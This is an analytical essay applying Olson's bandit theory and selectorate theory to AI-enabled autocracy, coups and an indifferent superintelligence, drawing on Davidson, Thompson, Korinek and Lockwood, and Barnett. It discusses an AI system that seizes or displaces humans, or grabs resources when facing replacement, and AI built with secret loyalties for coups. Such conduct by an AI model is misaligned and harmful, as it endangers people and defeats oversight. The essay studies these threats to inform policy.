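In *AI as Social Technology* (2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue against expecting AGI to produce a bureaucracy without human officials. Even if they are right, a ruler might need far fewer officials than he does now. Selectorate theory implies that a ruler who depends on a small circle can reward its members well and neglect everyone else.

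According to Kulveit and colleagues, a government that relies on soldiers cannot treat their families too badly, and the soldiers can refuse to shoot. Automated weapons would remove both restraints, while automated surveillance could stop a protest before it grew. Carvalho cites research by Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that these purchases help to quell it. This research shows how AI strengthens a security force, but those governments still rely on human police, so it doesn't show how a state would behave without them.

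In Myerson's 2008 model, a leader accepts constitutional checks to convince his army that he will pay it. Machines would also remove that reason, because they would expect no reward.

### When patience stops helping

A ruler with surveillance and machines that follow his orders could keep his yearly risk of overthrow far below the roughly 17% at which the ruler in the earlier example began to plunder. That would be good for his subjects as long as they were worth taxing. He would also have less reason to keep them uneducated for his own safety.

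Once people are worth less to a ruler than the resources they use, a long time horizon works against them. Suppose he collects 0.25 a year from them but could get 1 a year by using their land and electricity elsewhere. Displacing them would gain him 0.75 a year, but he would have to spend 5 once to overcome their resistance. With a 20% yearly risk of overthrow, he values the total gains at about 3.1, so he leaves the people where they are. If nobody can overthrow him, he values the gains at 15 and displaces them. A patient ruler is more dangerous here because displacement is an investment that he makes once and that pays him for as long as he rules.

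Automated force would also make resistance cheaper to overcome. If the cost fell from 5 to 3, even the insecure ruler would go ahead.

### How a balance of power could end

Citizens of a democracy start from a better position than the subjects of an autocrat. Olson argued that democracy emerges when people overthrow an autocrat and no leader among them is strong enough to replace him. The rival groups must also be safe from conquest by a neighbour and live mixed together, since otherwise each leader could set up a small autocracy in his own region. In those conditions each leader does better by sharing power than by risking a fight he may lose, so in Olson's account democracy does not begin with kinder or more far-sighted rulers. His main example was England after 1689. Decades of conflict had left no faction able to dominate the others, so the factions agreed on a limited monarchy, a stronger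 parliament and independent courts.

If democracy depends on a balance like this, anything that lets one group overpower the rest could end it. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe how AI might let a group do that, though they reason from how coups work rather than from Olson. Someone who wants to seize power today needs many soldiers and officials to help, or at least stand aside, but with enough capable AI systems he might not need them.

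Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways to seize power with AI. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems loyal to him personally. Someone at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into systems that the army and government later adopt. A small group could also keep exclusive control of AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. In each case, one person or a small group would gain the strength of a large organization without having to persuade large numbers of people to cooperate.

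AI could also help preserve the balance if many groups had it. Drago and Laine cite work by MacInnes and colleagues on bronze and iron weapons. Bronze was scarce, so only a small elite could fight with it, and that elite dominated everyone else. Iron later made it possible to arm large numbers of ordinary men, and power and wealth became more evenly spread. Carvalho considers a future in which advanced AI is cheap enough for small organizations and every country to run their own. Cheap software would not preserve the balance, though, if one group controlled most of the drones and data centres.

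To prevent such an advantage, *AI-Enabled Coups* mainly recommends that developers train AI systems to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check the systems for hidden loyalties, and share access to the strongest ones among several institutions. Under Olson's theory, sharing access matters most, because it would leave rival groups able to resist any one of them that broke the rules.

### What voters could still tax

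If the balance holds, voters keep their formal power over taxation even when their work is worth little. They could vote to tax the companies that own the machines, but it is unclear whether there would be enough to tax.

Korinek and Lockwood calculate how much a government could raise from wages as machines replace labour. In their model, the largest possible share of national output that it could collect is

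(1 − α) / (1 + ε(1 − α))

where α is capital's share of income and ε measures how strongly people reduce their work when their after-tax pay falls. If ε is 0.5 and capital earns a third of income, the limit is 50% of output. If capital earns 90%, it is less than 10%. The revenue-maximizing tax rate on wages meanwhile rises from 75% to about 95%, because pay goes up more strongly when people work less, and this protects the tax base. So a ruler who cared only about revenue would take a larger fraction of whatever people still earned.

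A government could replace the lost revenue. Korinek and Lockwood recommend first taxing consumption and income from things in fixed supply, such as land and radio spectrum. They estimate that a 37.5% consumption tax would raise as much as all current US taxes. A consumption tax works less well if AI businesses reinvest nearly everything they earn and people consume little. The government would then have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate is one minus the public's discount factor, or about 4% if people value next year's consumption 96% as much as this year's.

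Korinek and Lockwood call this a harvesting problem. They do not cite Olson, but the problem closely resembles his rancher with his cattle, because a society that takes too much now will have less to harvest later. A selfish ruler with the same patience would choose the same 4% but keep the money, and his encompassing interest would be in the machines instead of the people. Korinek and Lockwood assume a government that wants its citizens to be well off, so their results show that a state could afford to support people after labour income shrinks, but not that it would choose to.

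In a democracy, voters would make that choice, though they could face practical limits. Carvalho expects AI companies to shift profits to tax havens, and countries outside the United States would find it especially hard to tax American firms. Drago and Laine add that a state taxing AI heavily to pay for a basic income might fall behind its rivals.

Voters might also tax too much. In Olson's model, a majority that earned nothing in the market would tax the owners of AI as an autocrat taxes his subjects, at the rate that raised the most money. In the earlier example, a ruling group stopped taking transfers for itself once it earned a third of market income. The algebra is the same whether that income comes from wages or shares, so citizens who owned a large part of the AI economy would have reason to let it grow. Korinek and Lockwood discuss giving citizens a stake through a public investment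 fund like Norway's or a policy that gives every citizen shares in AI companies. Citizens are in a stronger position to demand such a stake while governments and companies still need their work.

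## A superintelligence as the settled bandit

In most of these scenarios, people give the orders and AI systems carry them out. Many AI safety researchers worry more about an *artificial superintelligence* (ASI) that pursues its own goals. An ASI is an AI system far more capable than any human at practically every task. Land, energy and materials would help it reach almost any goal, and people might be unable to stop it from taking the resources they have. These researchers often conclude that an ASI that didn't care about people would destroy them.

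The economist Henry Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses Olson's theory to argue that this doesn't follow. (The paper first circulated in November 2025, and the June 2026 revision keeps its main claims.) Thompson imagines an ASI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible and gives human welfare no weight. It needs zinc, which people own, and stealing the zinc is cheaper than buying it. Thompson examines what might restrain the ASI in four cases, each of which gives people fewer defences than the last.

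### When people can punish it or leave

At first the ASI is weak enough to punish. If it steals zinc, a government can take the zinc back, fine the ASI, or cut its electricity and computing power. An ASI that expects this will buy the zinc, even though it doesn't care about the sellers. But the threat is credible only if punishing costs people less than the theft did. If a theft costs them 10 and punishing it would cost 15, they will put up with it, as societies put up with some crime. The ASI could exploit this by stealing a little at a time, although a government that expects more thefts has a reason to punish even small ones.

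Thompson then assumes the ASI is too strong for any government. Several equally strong ASIs each hold a territory, and people can move part of their zinc production from one to another. If the local ASI takes everything, people leave and its income falls permanently. A patient ASI therefore takes only as much as it can without driving them away. Thompson calls this a "market for theft".

People gain from moving only if the next ASI takes less. Thompson assumes that it does, perhaps because it needs less zinc or is kinder, but doesn't show why competition would make an ASI take less. The ASIs might also agree not to compete. If people can flee to a rival ASI, that rival is also close enough to invade. In Congo, richer mines attracted more attacks, and Olson expected rulers with uncertain borders to plunder. So rival ASIs protect people only if they compete for residents without fighting over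 the territory.

### When people are trapped

Thompson then removes the rivals, drawing directly on Olson's 1993 article and later paper with McGuire. One ASI now rules everyone, and nobody can punish or escape it. Let S be what it gets by seizing everything now, s its yearly take afterwards, and T the yearly tax it could collect instead. Thompson assumes that S is the largest of the three and s the smallest, because people who have lost everything have little reason to produce more zinc.

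If the ASI's discount factor is δ, taxing forever is worth T/(1 − δ) to it. Seizing everything is worth S + δs/(1 − δ). It prefers to tax if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ)

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives T ≥ S − δ(S − s), which rearranges to

δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Olson's bandit faced the same test. With S = 100, T = 25 and s = 5, the ASI taxes if δ is at least 0.79.

Thompson expects an ASI to easily meet Olson's condition that a settled bandit have a long time horizon. Human rulers die, but a digital system can keep backups and has no natural lifespan, so nearly all of its existence lies in the future. It might limit its own power, for example by fixing its tax rate, so that people would invest more. Olson's autocrats also wanted people to invest more, but no court could hold them to their promises. Thompson doesn't say who could make an ASI keep its promises.

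An ASI that could last forever may not expect to. If its developers plan to replace it next year, or another ASI is about to overtake it, it has reason to take what it can now. Thompson's argument is most convincing for an ASI that has already won control and faces no remaining threats.

### When the ASI has one chance to take

In what Thompson calls the bleakest case, the ASI has no future stake. This might happen if many ASIs had weak claims to the same zinc and each got one chance to grab it. The argument comes from the economist Peter Leeson's work on banditry in precolonial west central Africa.

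People first choose how much to produce. If they produce a lot, the ASI steals it, so they produce only enough to live on. Robbing them then gains the ASI less than ignoring them. If it wants more zinc, it has to pay in advance and wait for people to make it. Suppose buying zinc this way is worth 20 to the ASI when the zinc arrives, and ignoring people is worth 15. It will pay if its discount factor over the wait is at least 0.75. If it is less patient, it leaves people alone, and they survive but stay poor.

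This threat doesn't require people to organize. Each person already has a reason to produce little if an ASI will steal the rest, just as Olson's villagers did when bandits roamed. But the threat works only if the ASI can't force anyone to work and has no use for the land people live on. Thompson says people's welfare gets worse from case to case, yet buying on credit gives them the same payoff as ordinary trade, and both are better for them than being taxed. An ASI that has to pay in advance is a weaker opponent than one that rules everybody.

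Thompson concludes from these cases that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: people cannot credibly punish the ASI, they cannot leave, and the ASI is myopic, meaning it cares little about the future.

### When seizing pays every year

Thompson's list is incomplete, because the result for trapped people also depends on T being greater than s. This was a safe assumption about human bandits, because a warlord who seized every field in his district would still need peasants to work them. An ASI with enough robots could run the farms and mines itself, so s should include whatever it can produce with the property it has taken, as well as what it can still extract from the former owners.

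Suppose this raises s from 5 to 30, while S is still 100 and T is still 25. Restraint now requires 70δ ≥ 75, or a δ of at least 1.07, which is impossible because the discount factor is below 1. Seizure brings the ASI 100 instead of 25 in the first year and 30 instead of 25 in every later year, so however patient the ASI is, no future loss deters it from seizing.

The ASI might lose more than it gained by fighting people. In the comments on *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that trading with a weaker party can take less effort than exterminating it. If mosquitoes could keep a bargain, for example, the reader thought people would do better to give them stored blood than to hunt them all down. Another reader replied that an ASI would have to make the effort of killing people only once, and would then have their energy more or less forever.

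Which of them is right depends on the numbers put into Thompson's formula. Suppose war would leave the ASI 100 worse off in the first year, while peace would leave it 100 better off, but war would then let it collect 30 a year instead of 25. The ASI will attack only if its discount factor is above about 0.96. A more patient ASI is therefore more dangerous, as is the human ruler who could gain by displacing his people.

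Some researchers want to build AI systems that optimize only for the near term, since long-range plans give an AI more reason to seek power. In the revised version of the paper, Thompson warns that building such myopic systems could backfire, because they would have no stake in what people produce later. This is right if seizure brings immediate gains and reduces later income, but myopia protects people if seizure brings large losses now and gains later.

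The payoffs would also change over time, although Thompson holds them fixed. A new ASI with few robots would need people to run mines and power stations, so s would be low at first and rise as the ASI built machines to replace them. A patient ASI could tax people moderately for decades and then displace them once s exceeded T, so people could infer little from its earlier restraint about how it would treat them later.

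### Is people's work worth their keep?

Thompson's best defence of the assumption is in a footnote about comparative advantage. This is the economist David Ricardo's principle that two parties can both gain from trade even if one is better at making everything. An ASI might mine zinc much faster than people do, but mining it would leave less time for harder problems.

Suppose the ASI's computing is worth 1,000 an hour when it designs spacecraft. It could mine a tonne of zinc in an hour, while people need 100 hours. Each tonne people mine saves the ASI an hour worth 1,000, so an hour of their work is worth 10 to it.

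*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models this formally for an economy with AGI. In the model, a worker's pay settles at or below the value of the computing power needed to replace him. Pay stays above zero, even though labour's share of national income shrinks towards zero. Average wages are higher than before AGI "if compute and human skill are the only scarce resources" (Restrepo, quoted in Fortune, 2026).

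But people also need land and energy. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky raised this objection in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), a year before Thompson's *Some Economics of Artificial Super Intelligence*. Ricardo's arithmetic assumes that the workers go on existing. It doesn't show that their work is worth more than the resources that keep them alive. European settlers could profit from trading with Native Americans and still profit more from taking their land. There have been few direct replies to Thompson. The economics blog Marginal Revolution welcomed the paper as a start on a literature but didn't assess its argument.

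In the zinc example, suppose that for each hour a worker works, the ASI could earn 12 by putting the land and energy that support him to another use. His work is worth 10 an hour, so the ASI loses 2 an hour by keeping him. If the ASI's computing time is valuable because it has better uses, land and energy are valuable for the same reason, so the comparison has to include what they could earn elsewhere.

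Horses went through something similar. A commenter on *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* (2024) says the US horse population fell from about 20 million in 1912 to 4.5 million in 1959. It has since recovered to around 6.65 million. The commenter attributes the recovery to people's enjoyment of riding, but Thompson's ASI would have no such fondness for people.

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, puts the problem in a standard model where output is

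Y = A·Lᵃ·Kᵇ·Wᶜ

Here A is the level of technology, L is labour by people and AGI together, K is capital and W is land. The exponents add to 1. In a competitive market, an hour of labour earns a·Y/L. If L and K grow by the same factor while land stays fixed, wages are divided by that factor raised to the power c. With c = 0.1, a thousandfold increase would halve wages and a millionfold increase would cut them to a quarter, unless technology improved enough to compensate.

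Barnett thinks technology might do so for many years, but not forever, because innovation has physical limits. He puts the chance that human wages fall below subsistence at about one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. He adds that low wages wouldn't necessarily mean starvation, because people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. If an ASI owned everything and cared nothing for its subjects, they would have none of these.

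In a reply to readers of his newsletter Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith insists that cheaper AI can't eliminate comparative advantage as long as some limit, such as the supply of computing power, applies to AI and not to people. Readers objected that AI can be copied. Smith is right that copying doesn't make the principle false, but each extra copy has a less valuable use than the one before, so a person's work saves less by freeing an AI for other tasks. Commenters on *Comparative advantage and AI* say Smith also accepts that people could be in trouble if they had to outbid AIs for farmland and electricity.

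Comparative advantage therefore gives people's work some value, but Thompson's argument requires that work to be worth more than everything the ASI could do with their resources. This is most plausible early on. Estimates cited by Restrepo imply that all human brains together still have tens of thousands to millions of times the computing power of all the world's computers, so an ASI that arrived soon might find people's work valuable. But the same estimates put the long-run limit for computers at 10⁵⁴ operations a second, at least 10²⁶ times what all human brains can do.

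### A rational slave-owner

Even if people's work was worth enough to cover what they need to live, they might get no more than that. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that Ricardo's traders own themselves and can refuse to trade. A conqueror would also assign people to the work they do best, but they would have to obey him or die.

Thompson accepts that the model fits a "rational slave-owner" as well as a tax collector. A slave-owning ASI would provide food, health care and education where these raised output, and would avoid torture that reduced it. Thompson counts this as some protection against pointless cruelty. The ASI would protect people only while they were useful, so someone too old or ill to work would be a cost to it.

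Slavery might also give an ASI a stronger reason to keep people alive than taxation does. Suppose people produce 100 a year and need 20 to survive. A tax collector has to leave them enough to make work worthwhile. An ASI that could watch every worker might force them to work and take 80. Keeping them would then bring in far more than the 30 it could earn by displacing them, and a discount factor of only 0.29 would be enough to stop it from doing so. Even if people survive, as Thompson argues, they could be left with almost nothing.

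### Bribing an ASI that wants nothing

Thompson also considers an ASI that doesn't need anything people make. It has little reason to rob them, but it might poison their air or water while pursuing its goals. Following the economist Ronald Coase, Thompson suggests that people could pay it to stop, provided they could define and enforce the bargain cheaply. They would be willing to pay more to stop greater harm.

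If the ASI is self-sufficient, they have nothing to bribe it with, however willing they are to pay. If they do have something it wants, the ASI could take it by force unless one of Thompson's other protections still worked.

It also doesn't help much that an ASI might have to give up very little to spare people. Yudkowsky calculates that Earth receives about half a billionth of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the businessman Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and he doesn't give $77 to everyone who wants it. Someone could offer him a biscuit for $77, but he would have to want it and be unable to buy one for less elsewhere.
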